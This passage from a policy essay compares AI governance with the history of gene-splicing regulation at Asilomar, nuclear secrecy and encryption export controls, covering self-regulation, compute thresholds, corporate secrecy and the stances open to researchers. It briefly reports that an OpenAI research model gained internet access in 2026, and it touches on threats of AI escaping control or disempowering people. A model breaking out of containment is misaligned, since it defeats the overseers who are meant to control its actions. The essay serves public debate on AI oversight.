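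Hurlbut complains instead that the Asilomar model lets scientists decide which questions count. He made the case with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The biologists of 1975 concentrated on laboratory accidents and did not consider the deliberate release of altered organisms, or what patents and new crops would do to farmers. Those questions arose later in the long fight over genetically modified crops, which involved wrecked test plots, consumer boycotts and a case at the World Trade Organization. By then, the three argue, scientists tended to blame opposition on ignorance. In a similar dispute over AI, Gebru and Bender objected in 2023 that talk of extinction was pushing labour practices and accountability off the agenda.

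One of the four non-scientists at the 1975 conference has given the best answer to Hurlbut. Twenty-five years later, this participant brought many of the conference's leaders back to Asilomar, with historians and ethicists, to ask whether the same result would still be possible. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the group agreed that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions. The later debate over editing human embryos supports this view. That debate included ethics from the start and involved far more people, as Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND research institute. After a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, leading scientists could not agree even on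 whether to call for a moratorium.

Narrowing the questions is therefore a reasonable way to reach agreement, but somebody else then has to take up the questions left out. The organisers in 1975 made no arrangement for that.

Others defend early rules written by experts, if officials can loosen them later. Berg and Singer made this case for the NIH guidelines, and Vermeer thinks something like the biologists' approach could suit AI that is dangerous but cheap to build. Critics reply that rules stay in force after the fears behind them have faded. The biochemistry blog Sandwalk (2007) complained that gene splicing was clearly harmless by 1980, but strict rules were already in place and experts' opinions no longer mattered. This overstates the delay, since NIH moved most work with the laboratory strain K-12 to its lowest precautions in January 1980.

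A better objection is that the two dangers develop differently. Biologists' fears shrank as they learned more about E. coli K-12, which was much the same bacterium in 1982 as in 1975. New AI models with new abilities come out every few months, so a rule that is too strict for this year's models may be too weak for next year's. Officials would need a quick way to tighten AI rules as well as to relax them.

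Loke asked a more practical question, what makes self-regulation likely at all. His six cases suggested five conditions:

- People can see the danger.
- The government seems ready to step in if researchers do nothing.
- The field or industry is small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort.
- So do some eminent scientists.

AI in 2026 meets several of these conditions. Hinton and Bengio have given warnings, officials have already intervened, and only a few companies lead the field. But those companies have paused only separately and briefly. Gatekeepers are weaker than in biology, because a company can release a model without a journal's approval. Loke also acknowledged that six cases can prove little. He called Szilard's case one of the two most successful, but Katja Grace's study of Szilard found limited or ambiguous success at best, according to Hatz.

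### Differences between AI and the older fields

Paul Berg wrote in 2008 that most gene splicers of the 1970s worked in public institutions, and so could meet and speak freely. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* adds that most AI scientists work for private companies. This contrast is slightly overstated. Yi shows that the 1974 experiment that put frog genes into bacteria excited entrepreneurs and alarmed biologists, and more than a thousand AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. A more important difference is that a funding condition reaches only people who take the money. NIH could bind the biologists because it paid them, but a government that wants to bind AI companies needs a statute or an emergency power. The government may also run short of independent advisers. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns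 that the companies are drawing away the professors and students whose expertise society needs to govern them.

AI is also a much bigger field. Eleven scientists signed the 1974 letter, and the about 150 people at Asilomar could plausibly speak for gene splicing. Katja Grace's 2023 survey went to more than 18,000 AI researchers, judging by its response rate. Loke quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that biology itself had grown too large and too commercial for another voluntary consensus. But perhaps only the people trying to build the most powerful systems need to agree. Loke gives the example of companies that make DNA to order, which agreed to screen their customers when four firms held 80 percent of the market.

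A high cost of entry keeps that group small. Gene splicing needed only benchtop equipment, so it could be done in any city, while a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, bases its proposal on this need for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

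Simple arithmetic explains the limit of 16 chips. Each chip does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them working half the time need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the rule on approval but would take years to break the ban. However, better methods let each operation achieve more. Two downloadable models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with only about four and five times the banned amount of computation. High costs make regulation easier for now, but they are a poor reason to expect a fixed threshold to last.

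Secrecy makes outside checks harder. Beecher could find his cases in published papers, but nobody could do the same for GPT-4, because OpenAI refused to say how it trained the model, citing competition and safety. This is an argument for laws that require companies to report incidents and admit inspectors. Some secrecy is a precaution, since a stolen model could do harm, but the nuclear precedent suggests that secrets will not last long. Hatz describes how the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project and concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even with that project's level of security.

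Earlier researchers mostly risked grants, promotion or the chance to be first. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the stock and options it had granted to employees were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. The company had about 5,300 employees. Such sums give people a reason to play down the danger and a stronger reason to exaggerate what a rule would cost, the point on which self-interest distorted the older forecasts most. Money can also make people independent enough to resign and say why, and Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees now hold more than $10 million each. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*.

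International rivalry is stronger too. Europeans in 1974 worried about falling behind the Americans, but neither side thought losing the race would endanger its country. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that an American pause alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The competition argument is therefore stronger against a long national pause than it was in surgery or gene splicing, but it is much weaker against tests and incident reports, which take days or weeks. An international agreement would be difficult for a different reason. In 1946 the United States proposed placing nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as a plan to lock in the American lead. China could make the same objection to any AI treaty that froze the two countries at their current positions.

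The last difference is whether anyone can test the danger safely. Rowe and Martin could test spliced bacteria on mice, and AI researchers can do something similar for particular abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research to see how close the systems were to improving themselves. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers, and the team plans to repeat the test with better models. But Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest problems of control will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Containment can fail before then, as OpenAI discovered in September 2026, when a research model gained access to the internet. Regulators should therefore not expect one reassuring experiment to settle whether AI is dangerous.

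### The comparison with encryption

AI models resemble encryption software in two ways that made the export controls of the 1990s hard to defend. Anyone who has a copy can make another, and the same program can be used for defence or attack. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, finds flaws in software, which helps both engineers who want to repair them and thieves who want to exploit them. Vermeer warns policymakers not to rely on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He found that the encryption controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption around the world, but that the determined users who worried the government most could still get it.

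The controls of June 2026 show one limit of the comparison. Anthropic disabled its two best models for all customers within hours of the order, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. No order could have disabled PGP that way, because its users had the program on their own computers. Anthropic's customers used models that ran on machines the company controlled, so the government needed only one company to comply. Models that a developer publishes for download are much more like PGP, because nobody can recall the copies.

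Computing power also limits the comparison with Zimmermann. He needed no special equipment to write his program, whereas training a frontier model requires chips that officials can look for. Vermeer compared four older technologies and found that only encryption lacked physical parts that a government could control, so today's largest models are closer to nuclear technology in this respect. He thinks aggressive controls may do more harm than good if ordinary computers ever become good enough to train dangerous models.

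Another difference is that encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds security flaws favours attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. Restricting such a model may keep it from criminals, or it may leave the owners of vulnerable systems without the best tool for repairing them. The encryption dispute offers little help in judging which.

### The choices open to an AI researcher

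Earlier researchers tried most of the responses now available to AI researchers.

| Stance | Who took it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the limit | Halvorson's coalition, 1977 | Congress passed no gene-splicing law |
| Self-regulate | Berg's group, 1974 | Laboratories kept the halt, and NIH then wrote binding rules |
| Help write the rules | Biologists on the NIH committee, 1975 to 1982 | Rules stricter than the conference had asked for, which NIH later relaxed |
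| Ask for law | Singer, 1977 | Congress did not act, and companies stayed outside the rules |
| Widen who decides | Biologists who brought a city councillor into the Harvard dispute, 1976 | A citizens' board, then an ordinance that outlasted most of the federal rules |
| Ask for a ban | Signer, 1977 | Nothing, and the research proved mostly safe |

Researchers who opposed a law often defeated it, but this did not prevent government intervention. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, yet federal officials used export powers to force two models off the market in June 2026.

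Self-regulation depends on whether people believe it. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the biologists as taking responsibility by publicly announcing their own restraint. Anthropic's delay of its next model is a similar act. But the biologists' rivals joined them, and a government agency then enforced the rules, whereas Anthropic can reverse its decision in January.

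Researchers have the most influence over the details of rules when they help write them, as Bengio did with the European code and Li did with California's second attempt. This also exposes them to Hurlbut's criticism that experts choose the questions. That criticism is harder to answer when the experts' employers will have to follow the rules.

Researchers who ask for regulation have to decide how much to ask for. Amodei at first wanted Congress to start with transparency rules, then use what they revealed to design stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that he also expected very powerful AI within one or two years, which left no time for the second step. The objection was fair, since California's transparency law took effect more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for outside tests, audits and a speed limit all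 at once.

Few AI researchers have tried to involve more people in decisions about their field. At the Cambridge hearing in 1976, a protester held a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", and Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* reports that the historian Luis Campos sees the same question of representation in today's disputes. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts that Campos helped gather 300 people from six continents at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology, twice as many people as in 1975. Attendance was still by invitation, though, whereas the Cambridge board had influence because the city council could turn its advice into law.

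Kapoor and colleagues would put less weight on limiting research. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but at a pace set more by how fast people and organisations adapt than by how fast the technology improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to misuse and accidents, and they want institutions to reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will delay the cures, and Kapoor and colleagues would rather redesign drug testing than ignore or defend the delay. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, also ask scientists to help reform universities, professional societies and democratic bodies.

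Encryption offers a precedent for this approach. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended, among other things, helping the police adapt to encryption, and the operation against EncroChat later showed that they could, though with some drawbacks. But adapting took more than twenty years, and encryption is a tool with no abilities of its own.

People who want a prohibition think that institutions will not have that long, and that resilience will not help against a system that can disempower everyone. Kapoor and colleagues think some of these people make the same mistake as the AI companies by treating superintelligence as a force that will overcome every human obstacle. The two sides disagree about whether people will still be able to respond to AI after it has caused harm.

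Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. Their halt could last for decades, and it would also restrict some research on algorithms, because better algorithms can replace extra chips. No government put a ban that broad on any of the four older fields. Inman wanted something closer to it for cryptography but never got his law. American scientists could challenge such a ban in court, citing the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on cryptographers' ideas.
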